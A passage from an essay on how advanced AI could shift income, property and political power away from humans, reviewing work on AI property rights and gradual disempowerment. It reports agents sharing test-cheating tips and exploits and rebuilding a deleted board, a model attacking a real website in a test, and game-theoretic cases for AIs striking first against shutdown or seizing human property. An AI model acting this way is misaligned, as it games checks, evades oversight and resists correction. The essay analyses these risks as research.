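where *K* is capital, *L* is labour and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how readily firms replace one with the other. Most estimates put σ below 1. The exponent is then negative, and accumulating capital reduces its owners' share. Suppose automation raises σ to 2, capital starts with a third of all income, and capital per worker then grows a hundredfold. Capital's share rises to 83%. But output per worker grows sixteenfold, so wages still quadruple. In this example, workers lose most of their share of the economy while becoming much richer.

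Trammell and Patel expect a more extreme outcome, in which capital replaces labour so completely that capital's share of income approaches 100%. The economist Brian Albrecht replies in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that this would require very specific conditions. Either capital and labour would have to be perfect substitutes, or capital would have to keep earning enough to attract new savings however much of it already existed. Shortages of land could lower the return, and rapid progress would make last year's machines obsolete, so capital's share might stop at 60% or 70%. This is a good reason not to assume by default that labour's share will fall to zero. But Albrecht's model holds the number of workers fixed and doesn't allow for starvation, so it can't be used to predict whether the human population would decline as the horse population did.

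Even if humans as a whole owned all the capital, many people would own almost none of it. According to Trammell and Patel, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% held no shares in 2022. For the poorer half of Americans, housing is about half of their wealth, and an ordinary house in Kansas City contributes nothing to an AI supply chain. They conclude that only a global and steeply progressive tax on capital could keep inequality in check.

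Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, objects in *Dos Capital* that they worry about which humans would own everything but assume the owners would be human. Mowshowitz argues that if AIs may own capital, they will end up with all of it, because the best returns will go to the AIs that pursue them. This seems too quick, since people could hire equally good AIs to invest for them. AIs could still pull ahead by spending less. If both earn 20% a year, but humans spend 5% of their current wealth each year and AIs spend 1%, AI wealth doubles relative to human wealth about every twenty years. AIs would first need some capital, though, so Finnveden's doubt about where they would get it applies here too.

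AIs might not need to own wealth in their own names. Trammell and Patel expect charitable foundations to receive a growing share of income, especially those that commit to spending slowly. US foundations generally have to spend 5% of their assets each year. A foundation whose assets earned 40% a year, like the one that inherited the bookkeeping firm, could spend that 5% and still grow by a third annually. On paper, humans would control its wealth, even if the trustees only signed what an AI gave them.

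### Goods that growth cannot multiply

An automated economy could make far more meals and chips, but not much more coastline. Hanson distinguishes things people can buy more of as their own income grows from things like houses with a sea view, where it matters how much richer other people are. If their incomes grow faster than yours, you may be outbid for those houses even as you get richer.

Hanson adds that this is a reason to want neighbours whose values differ from yours. If they prefer mountains, their money does not threaten your sea view. Similarly, the misaligned bookkeeping agent cares about the weather on distant planets and would not compete with humans for beaches. But it would need electricity and space for its computers, as would almost any agent with large ambitions, so its unusual values protect people's sea views much better than their power supply.

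Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to sunlight. People could keep buying it from AIs only if they could turn it into something worth more to the AIs than what the AIs could make with it themselves. He thinks it would be odd if they could. People who already owned the sunlight would not have to meet this condition to keep it, as long as the AIs respected their ownership.

Scarcity of natural resources is a modest problem for now. Trammell and Patel estimate that owners of natural resources receive around 5% of world income, and note that the price of a median US house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. They expect this share to stay low for a long time, but eventually to approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories fill the world.

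Long before that, rising land prices could cancel out a large rise in income. Suppose a tenant earns $50,000 and spends $15,000 on rent. If the tenant's income triples while the rent rises tenfold, rent takes the entire $150,000, however cheap everything else has become. A neighbour who owns an identical home could stay, or sell and live on the proceeds.

A government could tax land and give tenants some of what landowners gain. Trammell and Patel consider such a tax unusually efficient because landlords can't respond by moving land abroad or producing less of it. The tax can't raise more than land and other resources earn, so they think it would raise too little to contain inequality today. But if resources came to earn most of the world's income, it could raise far more, provided that people could still make the owners pay it.

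## Whether shared law would protect people the economy no longer needs

People who live on rent or dividends need others to respect what they own. If AIs did all the work and commanded most of the force, why would they keep paying rent to humans? One answer is that humans and AIs would live under the same law, which the AIs would need for their dealings with each other. Robin Hanson gave an early version in 2009. Salib and Goldstein later based a version on trade. Guive Assadi, who works at a company that sells training environments to AI labs, has based one on property, and he intends it to hold even if human work is worthless.

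### Law-abiding neighbours

Hanson argued that people should care more about whether future robots obey the law than about whether they share human values. He compared the choice to emigration. Someone forced to leave their country would look for one where employers wanted their skills, goods were cheap and theft was rare, and would care little about how its inhabitants answered survey questions about values. Once robots became vastly more capable than people, the choice would be more like picking a country to retire to, because a retiree has few skills to sell and mainly needs the locals not to take her savings.

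In a follow-up post, *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* (2009), Hanson explained why a majority might not rob people it no longer needs. The rest of society could rob its retirees today and stop supporting them. But the robbery would be hard to organise, and a majority that had done it once could more easily do it again, so many of the robbers would have to worry about being the next victims. Groups that live and work among everyone else have extra protection, because they hear of such plans early and can retaliate or suggest another victim. Hanson therefore wanted robots to become powerful gradually, under the same law as everyone else.

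Retirees are weak evidence that shared law would protect people the economy no longer needs, since most people are fond of their parents. The AI researcher Katja Grace made this point in a discussion of whether law could restrain AIs that care nothing for humans. She suggested looking at people the majority would happily rob, such as criminals and hated minorities. Her impression, which she had not researched in depth, was that societies treat these groups badly but still much better than they would without law.

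Grace describes law as a standing commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is being robbed. A would-be robber has to recruit allies who together hold most of the power, and anyone he approaches may report him. This obstacle does not depend on compassion and could protect even powerless humans, as long as power was spread among many AIs and most of them kept the commitment.

Hanson's advice is useful only if developers can build law-abiding agents, and the incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 show that they can't yet do so reliably. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents took over a wiki and used it to swap tips on cheating in the company's tests. According to Scientific American, agents also spent weeks sharing exploits and passwords through OpenAI's internal software, and when the company deleted their message board, they built another. The Next Web's *Anthropic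 scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes tests in which Anthropic told Claude models that they were in a simulation but had connected them to the internet by mistake. One model attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Anthropic found that its models kept to the exercise and hid nothing, but when it edited a transcript to make clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked. These incidents are good evidence that agents often treat rules as obstacles to finishing a task, but poor evidence about how agents with property would behave, because none of these agents owned anything it could lose.

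### Many small trades instead of one big fight

Salib and Goldstein start from current law, under which an AI is its owner's property. The owner may delete or retrain it at any time, and has a reason to do so whenever a better-aligned replacement comes along. A misaligned AI can foresee this and has a reason to strike first. *AI Rights for Human Safety* models the situation as a game in which each side either attacks the other or ignores it. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AI down or changing its goals. For AIs, it means permanently stopping humans from pursuing theirs. The AIs' payoff comes first in each cell:

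| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. If the other side attacks, attacking yields 1,000 instead of 0, and if the other side stays peaceful, it yields 5,000 instead of 3,000. So both sides attack and end up with 1,000 each, although both could have had 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The exact numbers are arbitrary because the result depends only on the order of the payoffs.

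Threatening to punish the AIs would not help, because they already expect humans to shut them down. A legal right not to be deleted might help, but only if the payoffs are favourable. Suppose that under this right, an AI that obeys its human exploiters gets 1,500 and they get 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to fighting, which would get it 1,000, and the humans prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone, which would get them 3,000. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would be too little to divide for the AI to get more than 1,000 and the humans more than 3,000. AIs would also have reason to doubt the promise not to delete them, since humans would lose by keeping it.

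The two sides can't rely on a peace treaty either, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce it. But courts can enforce ordinary trades, such as an AI designing a vaccine in exchange for computing time. An honest trade gives each side 3, and no trade gives each 1. Without enforceable contracts, a party that takes the goods and gives nothing in return gets 5 and leaves the other with 0, which makes the trade a prisoner's dilemma. If a court makes cheaters compensate the other side, cheating brings only 2, so both sides prefer to keep their word.

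A gain of 3 is tiny next to 5,000, but the parties can trade again and again, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking at the start. The large game now looks like this:

| | Humans attack | Humans keep trading |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs keep trading** | 0, 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

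To make these trades possible, Salib and Goldstein would give AIs contract and property rights like those of companies. They would not give AIs a right to copy or improve themselves or to keep their affairs private, since any of these could upset the balance of power.

Peace is now possible, but it isn't guaranteed. If one side expects an attack, its best reply is still to attack. Let *V* be what each side expects to earn from lasting trade, and *q* the probability it gives to the other side staying peaceful. If each side has to commit to one course, trading is the better bet only if

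*qV* > 5,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*), or equally *q* > 1,000/(*V* − 4,000).

Each side would have to be 99.9% sure the other would cooperate if *V* were 5,001, but only 10% sure if *V* were 14,000. Salib and Goldstein recognise this problem and think granting AIs rights would help by signalling that humans mean to cooperate.

Their treatment of time is less convincing. The figure of 1,667 trades ignores discounting, which means counting later gains as worth less than earlier ones. They suggest that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed to make peace worth more than attacking. But if every trade is worth 3 and an AI expects a 0.1% chance after each one that there will be no more, all its future trade is worth only 3/0.001, or 3,000, which is less than the 5,000 from attacking. Peace is worth more in the model only if trade grows more valuable over time or the risk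 of its ending is even smaller.

If human labour lost its value, people could sell their land and minerals for a while, but trade would end once they had nothing left to offer. Salib and Goldstein accept that AIs would then do best to seize whatever humans still had. They hope that comparative advantage will postpone this, perhaps indefinitely, but think that whether it does depends on which resources AIs lack. AIs that are short of chips could hire people to look after their servers in exchange for energy or medicines. If AIs are short of energy, however, every person they keep alive uses energy they want for themselves.

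Peace in the model also requires that neither side can foresee a last round. An AI that expected people to become useless in ten years would have a reason to attack before then, and humans who suspected this would have a reason to attack even sooner.

### The fear of being next

Assadi's argument in *The case for AI property rights* (2026) does not depend on humans being useful. Assadi imagines that people have become pure rentiers who own land, shares and data centres. AIs could take all of it, but would then have to worry that their own property might be taken too. Other AIs would share this worry and invest less, so the AIs that took the property would find less worth buying.

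On this view, secure property is a focal point, an arrangement that people keep to because they expect everyone else to keep to it. Assadi asks why the other 49 US states don't seize Alaska's roughly $1 trillion of property. They could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war. He thinks they hold back partly out of affection for Alaskans, but mainly because nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards. He also denies that respect for property is a human instinct which AIs might lack. Many hunter-gatherers made skilled hunters share their kills, and sometimes murdered those who refused.

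In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, host Daniel Filan pressed Assadi on this. Property rights are valuable because they encourage people to do useful things, so if humans do nothing useful, AIs would lose little by ending human property rights while keeping their own. Filan also sees himself as being in much the same position as an Alaskan, but an AI might not see itself as being in the same position as a human. It could adopt a rule that protects only owners who still produce something.

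Assadi replied that every AI will one day be obsolete. If there are three generations of AI, and the weakest is only slightly more capable than humans, that generation will have savings but no work once better models replace it. It will then be in the same position as the humans whose property it helped to take. A rule that takes property from those who are no longer useful is therefore bad for anyone who expects to become obsolete.

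Filan wondered whether developers might keep upgrading AIs so that none became obsolete, or whether progress might eventually stop. Assadi answered that people might then be upgradable too. He added that even AIs with nothing to fear would have to consider a general strike by weaker AIs that had reason to be afraid. Filan replied that the strongest AIs could kill the strikers and run copies of themselves on the hardware. Assadi thought the strikers might destroy the hardware first. He also thought that if small, cheap models remained the best choice for simple jobs, the strongest AIs would only have to build new ones to replace the strikers.

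The reply about obsolescence seems sound for an AI with long-term goals, like the bookkeeping agent with its weather simulations, which would want its savings to outlast its career. But how afraid would such an AI have to be? Suppose humans own a fraction *h* of all wealth and the AIs divide it among themselves in proportion to what each already has. Each AI's wealth then rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *h*). Suppose too that the robbery adds a probability *p* that the AI later loses everything. It gains on average only if

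(1 − *p*)/(1 − *h*) > 1, or equally *p* < *h*.

If humans own 18% of all wealth, as in year 40 of the earlier example, an added risk *p* of more than 18% is enough to deter the AIs from robbing them. If humans own 1%, a risk of just over 1% is enough. By this calculation, people become safer as their share shrinks, because there is less to steal. The calculation leaves out the cost of fighting and the harm to investment, which would both discourage theft further. But the result depends heavily on *p*. An AI that regarded humans as a special case would put *p* close to zero, and would then have a reason to rob them even if they owned very little.

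### Where Assadi expects it to fail

Assadi names three conditions under which AIs would have little reason to respect human property.

A single AI might become more powerful than everyone else combined, and then nobody with enough power to matter would be left to draw lessons from its behaviour. This could happen through a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve AI ever faster without needing more chips. Assadi cites a model in which this depends on how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if that number is above one and fizzles out if it is below. Estimates of the number vary widely, and Assadi gives an explosion a 5–10% chance. On AXRP, he put the risk of human extinction or enslavement at about 5–10% even if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Much of the risk that remains with property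 rights comes from the possibility of a single dominant AI.

AIs might also become so good at coordinating that they no longer need property rules to avoid conflict with each other. Assadi doubts this. Even perfectly rational parties can fail to reach a deal if each hides what it knows or can't bind its future self. Two AIs could jointly build a third to enforce their agreement, but one might hide a back door in it. Still, the message boards at OpenAI suggest that agents from the same company can already organise quite well without permission.

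A smaller advantage might be enough if it left humans compared with AIs as ants are compared with us. Assadi borrows Grace's observation that ants could clean our pipes for pay if we could explain the job to them. Humans can understand an offer, so AIs would not face this barrier. He adds that a man selling ice cream on a beach doesn't understand Amazon's corporate structure, yet Amazon doesn't take his ice cream. This comparison is weak, because courts and police stronger than Amazon protect the seller. Humans among much stronger AIs would have that protection only if AIs provided it.

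Filan drew a comparison with pigs, which in some sense understand that they don't want to die. People kill them anyway, and few have stopped because they worry about setting a bad example for future AIs. Assadi replied that animals don't observe a rule against killing either, and that most people have never thought about how AIs might treat them, whereas AIs would know from the start that more capable AIs were coming.

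The remaining danger is a rule that only AIs may own property. Assadi asks why the world should divide between humans and AIs when coalitions could just as well be mixed. He thinks denying AIs rights is the surest way to make that division matter, and he points to slave revolts that ended in massacres of free people.

Grace explains why a clear dividing line is dangerous. If everyone can see who the victims would be, each robber can expect the others on his side to join in, which makes the robbery easier to organise. The line also gives the robbers an obvious place to stop, so they need not fear being next. Grace would therefore like many kinds of robots and human-machine mixtures, all under the same laws. Salib and Goldstein's proposal fits this badly because, although AIs could own things and make contracts, the law would still treat them as a separate class, without the right to reproduce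 or keep secrets.

The fear of being next could also backfire. Filan imagined that each AI had a 0.5% chance of taking some human property, and that one theft would make others more likely. With 200 such AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one starts stealing is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. Assadi found this somewhat concerning but thought AIs might police one another to protect the system they all relied on.

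### The historical cases

Alaska is a thought experiment, so Assadi's evidence comes from cases of actual expropriation. Under War Communism, from 1918 to 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and seized grain from peasants. According to the figures he gave on AXRP, industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40% and the population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60%. The last figure is plausible, since Petrograd alone shrank from over two million people to about 700,000. But a civil war and a foreign blockade caused part of the collapse.

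More importantly, the Bolsheviks were taking grain from people who worked. Peasants who expected to lose their grain had good reason to plant less, whereas idle landlords have no work to cut back. After the Second World War, Japan's government forced landlords to sell most of their rented farmland at prices that inflation had reduced to almost nothing, and resold it to the tenants. Investment did not collapse, and the economy grew rapidly for two decades. Other owners could see that the measure would stop at landlords, as we would expect if Grace's argument is right.

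The Cherokee are a harder case for Assadi. In his account, Thomas Jefferson encouraged them to take up modern farming so they would need less land, and Andrew Jackson later broke the government's agreements and drove them out. Assadi considers this irrational as well as unjust, because it taught other tribes not to trust the United States. But the Cherokee had done much of what Hanson and Assadi recommend. They held treaties, farmed, traded with their neighbours and adopted a written constitution in 1827. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. Georgia still gave the land to white settlers by lottery. In 1838 the army marched most of the remaining Cherokee west, and thousands died.

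The dispossession of the Cherokee did not lead other American landowners to conclude that they would be next, because they could see that it was based on race and that they were safe. Even Jefferson's policy would have harmed the Cherokee. Assadi describes it as a partly coerced sale that might have left them with about a tenth of their land, and he calls it economically rational, though not necessarily just. AIs could treat humans the same way without feeling that their own property was less secure.

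Assadi regards Tasmania as the most plausible case in which taking everything was rational. British settlers were far more advanced than the Aboriginal Tasmanians, the two peoples had never shared a legal order, and he says the settlers had no authorities to negotiate with. That last claim is doubtful, because in the early 1830s a government agent, George Augustus Robinson, persuaded the surviving groups to give themselves up. The colony moved them to Flinders Island, where most of them died. The colony had also claimed to offer both peoples the same law. Around 1830 its governor distributed painted boards showing a settler and an Aboriginal man each being hanged for killing one of the other's people. In practice, the colony hanged Aboriginal men for killing settlers but never hanged a settler for killing an Aboriginal person.

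## How humans could lose control without any law being broken

The Cherokee and the Aboriginal Tasmanians lost their land because governments ignored the law or enforced it against one side only. People might also lose control under laws that everyone obeys and courts enforce evenly. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues in six steps that this could happen even if AI improves gradually and no AI ever tries to seize power.

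1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems on their side in two ways. They steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also run on human work and thought, so they have to keep people alive, fairly healthy and willing to cooperate.
3. If AI takes over the work, the systems no longer need people, and votes and purchases lose force too. The systems may then drift away from what people want.
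4. These systems already reward some things that are bad for people, such as addictive products. AIs would chase those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so people who lose influence over one will find it harder to keep influence over the rest.
6. If all of them drift, humans end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable to feed themselves. Kulveit and colleagues count a permanent loss of this kind as an existential catastrophe.

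The argument depends most on the third step. A vote counts only if officials act on the result and soldiers won't help the loser stay in office. A customer's choice matters to a firm only if customers like her account for a good part of its sales. If AIs staffed the ministries and did most of the buying, people could go on voting and shopping with much less effect. The size of the drop is hard to judge because no modern society has been able to do without its people.

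### Firms that keep humans in charge

Suppose one freight company has human managers who approve every route and price, while its rival has an AI that decides in seconds. If the approval adds cost without improving the decisions, customers will move to the rival. An owner who would rather keep the managers then has to replace them or close, so humans can lose control even if nobody involved wants them to.

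How fast this happens depends on the size of the AI's advantage. Suppose human-managed firms hold 99% of business capital and grow by 10% a year. AI-managed firms, starting with the other 1%, would catch up in about 103 years if they grew by 15% a year, and in about 28 years if they grew by 30%. The AI manager's losses at the Stockholm café suggest that human managers still do better in some businesses.

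The researcher Tom Davidson objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, that competition explains why humans might stop managing firms but not why they would stop owning them. A person can compete by letting AIs make as much money as possible without supervision, and still collect the profits. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to owners of capital, who are human. Davidson expects this to concentrate wealth among a few people, which is a different problem from humanity as a whole losing power.

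Kulveit replied that owners may have little say over income that others collect in their name. Britain's tax office still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king doesn't decide how the money is used. The bookkeeping firm's trustees are in much the same position. Kulveit also thinks that people without wages would depend more heavily on the state to protect their property. Davidson asked why, since owners already depend on the state completely. Someone answered on Kulveit's behalf that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. This seems right, and it means that human ownership is only as secure as the state's willingness to protect owners who do no work.

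### States that no longer need workers

A state needs people to pay its taxes, fight its wars and staff its offices. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can leak a plan or quietly fail to carry it out. If AIs did these jobs and AI companies provided the revenue, a government could ignore its citizens much more easily.

Automation would change where the revenue comes from, because governments now get more from taxes on labour than from anything else. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, which despite its title is a separate paper and argues for taxing the use of AI, take a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood. The largest share of GDP that a government can raise by taxing labour is

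(1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α)),

where α is capital's share of income and ε measures how easily the taxable labour base shrinks. With ε at 0.5, for illustration, the limit is 50% of GDP when capital receives a third of all income. If capital's share rises to 83%, as in the earlier example of automation, the limit falls to about 15%.

Irwin and colleagues want governments to make up the difference with a token tax, a surcharge on the units of text that AI models process. At 10%, a company would owe the government 10 cents for every $1 it billed a customer. According to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), US federal and state lawmakers are seriously discussing taxes on AI, and some of the money could pay for regulators to oversee the industry. Regulators badly need the funds, but their budget would then depend on the industry's sales.

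A token tax would keep the state partly dependent on people, because final customers pay it and it raises more when they have money to spend. But it exempts sales between businesses, so if AI-run firms came to trade mostly with one another, it would leave out most of the economy.

### The comparison with oil states

A rentier state gets most of its income from natural resources such as oil, so it doesn't need to tax its people's work. Irwin and colleagues cite Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as warnings of what happens when governments have little reason to look after their citizens. They say most people in such states live in abject poverty. Many Venezuelans do, but Saudi Arabia and Oman are high-income countries that give their citizens free schooling and healthcare.

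Evidence about political power is more relevant, but mixed. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth made countries less likely to be democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods in a 2011 study and found that they did not generally become less democratic as their resource income grew. Later work by Ross and Jørgen Andersen may explain the difference. Oil seems to have become an obstacle to democracy only in the 1970s, when many governments took over the industry from foreign companies and began to keep most of the profits. Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it has remained one since.

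Oil money seems to help autocrats stay in power more than it turns democracies into autocracies. This is mildly reassuring for people who live in democracies, although even the richest oil states have needed human soldiers and clerks.

Qatar and the United Arab Emirates fit the theory badly. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population and do most of the work, but they have few rights. Citizens, whose labour the state needs much less, live comfortably. Economic usefulness evidently doesn't guarantee good treatment and isn't always necessary for it. One explanation is that the ruling families need their citizens' loyalty to avoid being overthrown, but an army of AIs would reduce that need too.

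### Culture without its old limits

Until now, a way of life that made people unable to support themselves has tended to die out. The Shakers, an American sect that forbade sex, had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and now have a handful. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would remove this limit. If machines do the work, a movement hostile to work, family life or even human survival could spread without making its society poorer or weaker than its neighbours.

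Davidson disagrees with much of the paper but thinks this point is very good. Still, he expects people to remain the main customers for culture as long as they keep their wealth, and most customers have a strong survival instinct. People hooked on harmful content would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing.

Kulveit objected that culture shapes what customers want. Anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan influence right-wing debate on American Twitter, and even what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people behind them. Davidson answered that humans will own the AIs that produce culture. Ownership would help only if the owners cared about more than attention, and many companies already make money from clickbait.

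A commenter on Davidson's notes gave a better reason for hope. The French court read Voltaire, who was hostile to it, because the few writers who flattered it were much less witty. If AI makes wit easy to produce, groups that favour human control might make work as engaging as their opponents' with only 1% of the resources, and readers could choose by the message. This holds only if there is a limit to how engaging content can get and a small budget is enough to come close to it.

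### How one loss leads to another

Suppose the foundation behind the bookkeeping firm has become one of the country's largest taxpayers. It announces that it will build its next data centres wherever taxes on computing are lowest. The government cuts those taxes and makes up the loss with a tax on land. The foundation also pays for a popular news service, which truthfully reports that the data centres fund the hospitals. Voters come to see limits on AI firms as a threat to their healthcare and elect a party that promises to lift them. The firms grow faster, and the next government has even more reason to listen to them.

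Everyone in this story acts openly and within the law. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the general pattern, in which individually reasonable decisions may together weaken the institutions people use to challenge decisions and change course. Humans could then keep their formal authority but lose the influence that used to come with it.

Davidson asked why the economy, the state and culture shouldn't reinforce one another for the better, given that they serve people fairly well now. For instance, rich voters can fund campaigns, and the governments they elect can protect their wealth. Since feedback can make things better or worse, the pessimistic version depends on something making the first system serve people worse. In the six steps, that happens because people's work loses its value.

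### Taxes that savers cannot pay

The land tax in this story is a good example of how a sensible law could hurt people who live on savings.

A retired couple might own a home on land worth $200,000, along with $800,000 in shares that return 8% a year. They spend $40,000 a year and can easily afford a 3% land tax, which is $6,000 in the first year. But AI companies want land for data centres, and its price rises by 15% a year. After twenty years the tax is about $98,000 a year, and in the twenty-seventh year the couple's savings run out. Their land is then worth about $7.6 million, so they could sell it and move somewhere cheaper. But if land prices have risen as quickly everywhere, the money will buy only a similar plot with a similar tax bill.

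The couple would have been much safer owning a share of whatever was driving up the price of land. If their shares had also returned 15% a year, their savings would have lasted about a century. A tax on energy or raw materials would pose the same problem, because everyone needs some of both to live.

The fear of being next, which Assadi relies on, gives little protection here. AI firms would pay the same rate as everyone else and would have no reason to see the tax as theft, and they could afford it because they earn more from each acre. An exemption for people's homes would solve the couple's problem, and human voters would have good reason to demand one. Whether they got it would depend on how much the government still needed their support.

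### Whether honest advisers would be enough

Davidson finds it hard to see how the people at the top could lose power if AIs did what their users wanted. Only a few dozen people lead the United States, China and the main AI companies. Their AI advisers would warn them that they were about to lose control and could help them agree on how to prevent it. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power among humans, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also thinks that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AIs could be a grave mistake, because humans are often selfish and incompetent.

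Kulveit asked whom the AI advisers would be aligned to. AIs in a government department might serve the department rather than its head. Its human leaders would then end up signing whatever they were given. If the AIs served the president personally, a republic would become a dictatorship, and both officials and citizens would resist. Davidson asked why leaders wouldn't notice the first problem and change the AIs' goals, and why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't protect its people, as the state is formally supposed to.

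Davidson suggests giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests. This would make it much harder to deceive people about what they stood to lose. But a citizen whose AI warns her that a law will ruin her may still have no way to stop it.

Formal authority can also fade through disuse. No British monarch has refused to approve a bill passed by Parliament since 1708, although no law has removed the power. Kulveit uses the monarchy to argue that leaders could keep their titles but lose control. A commenter objected that kings lost power largely through violence. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688, so later kings knew what could happen to them if they resisted. The example therefore supports Kulveit's point about titles, but it is weak evidence that rulers give up real power without a threat.

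Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view, and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his story, hundreds of companies compete to sell AI products. Customers prefer AIs that flatter them and play down distant dangers, so companies stop offering blunter ones. Governments that want to cooperate cannot check each other's AIs, because none will let another's AI inspect its own. Each AI takes a little more of the world's resources for its own ends, and people adopt ideologies in which this is not a loss. Davidson still thinks a change this large is unlikely, partly because employees of AI companies would want truthful AIs for themselves.

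### What users of an AI assistant approve of

*Who's in Charge?*, which shares two of its four authors with *Gradual Disempowerment*, provides some evidence on whether people prefer advisers that serve them badly. It examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had other language models sort and summarise the conversations.

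The study looks for situational disempowerment, in which a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions become distorted. Its example is a plan to clear a forest. An AI might convince a resident that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into caring less about it than she really does, or draft a public comment for her that misstates her position.

The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for such harm. Doctors have this potential with every patient because they control the treatment and much of what the patient knows about it, but most don't abuse that control.

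Severe potential for harm most often involved distorted beliefs, which was the case in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 daily. In such a conversation, the assistant might confirm a user's delusion that the government was persecuting them. Actual harm is harder to detect, but the researchers found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had taken actions out of line with their values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, since someone who regrets following an AI's advice may never return to report it. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of harm appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

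The researchers also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Problematic conversations became more common over the year, possibly because different people were leaving ratings. More importantly for Davidson's story, users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, even when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs, though not when they had acted on the AI's advice and regretted it. But the researchers also tested a model of human preferences like those companies use to train assistants, and it neither clearly favoured nor clearly discouraged the harmful answers. So companies face some commercial pressure towards flattery, but the study gives no reason to think it is strong enough to drive honest AIs off the market.

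The study's low rates are not evidence against gradual disempowerment, because it measures something much narrower than humanity's collective loss of control. It covers a single company's product, analyzes each conversation in isolation, and defines disempowerment in terms of individuals. Under that definition, a resident who understands the plan for the forest and writes exactly the comment she wants is not situationally disempowered, even if the planning system ignores all public comments. Conversely, a country could keep firm control of its AIs while thousands of its citizens got terrible relationship advice.

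The researchers do suggest one way the small harms could lead to the large one. People working with AI assistants may outcompete people working alone, even if their work reflects their own values less faithfully. Important work could then drift away from human values before AIs replaced anyone.

### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. The scenarios describe plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the slide. Jedlička thinks they treat technology as the driver of history and leave out how people interpret it, organise against it and fight over it.

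Jedlička adds another mechanism, the self-fulfilling prophecy. If customers believe their bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. People likewise respond to what they expect of AI, so fear of losing control could start mass movements long before AIs could do most jobs. Other people would organise in AI's defence, and countries would respond differently. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of extremely advanced AI, whether or not such AI ever arrives.

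This is a fair criticism of gradual disempowerment as a forecast, because none of the six steps allows for people noticing what is happening and pushing back. It is a weaker objection to the claim that humans could lose control this way, because opposition may fail, or may succeed in some countries and leave those countries poorer and weaker than others that automate freely.

Past resistance was also strong partly because other people needed the resisters. Irwin and colleagues recount that British wages stagnated between about 1790 and 1830 while output per worker grew, and that hand-weavers had too little bargaining power to claim a share of what the power looms produced. Wages rose later, when factories needed large numbers of workers and those workers could strike. A movement against AI that relied on strikes, or on soldiers refusing orders, would have to win before employers and armies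 could manage without people.

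## Tolerance of law-abiding agents with different goals

People who join a movement against AI influence might be opposing AIs that have broken no law. Liberal societies usually leave law-abiding people alone, however strange their aims. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explores how far this tolerance should extend in *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024). Clippy is a stock character in writing on AI risk, an AI that turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips.

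### The humans who like paperclips

Carlsmith replaces the AI with an imagined human sect, founded in the 1960s, whose members are kind, cooperative and meticulous about the law. They most want to spend their own money on making paperclips. They keep neat stacks of boxes in their gardens, and the richer ones own warehouses. At first the sect is one minority among many. Its neighbours include a stamp collector, a Mormon and a man who watches trashy television in a drunken haze, and Carlsmith sees no reason to treat the sect differently from them.

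Then the sect grows. Its members are cleverer, more productive and better organised than almost everyone else, and their work makes other people richer and healthier. All their deals are voluntary, fully informed and good for both sides. They own a growing share of the country's capital, and they influence politics more openly than most of their rivals. Analysts predict that within a few decades the sect will be more powerful than all other groups combined, at a time when new technology will give the strongest group enormous influence over humanity's future.

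In the last stage, most of the resources of the future become paperclips. Carlsmith stipulates that the members never turn against anyone. Everyone else keeps secure property that is huge by today's standards and can use it as they like. But he cites an estimate that about twenty billion galaxies are within reach, so even if everyone else kept the whole Milky Way, they would have about one twenty-billionth of the total.

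### Two worries

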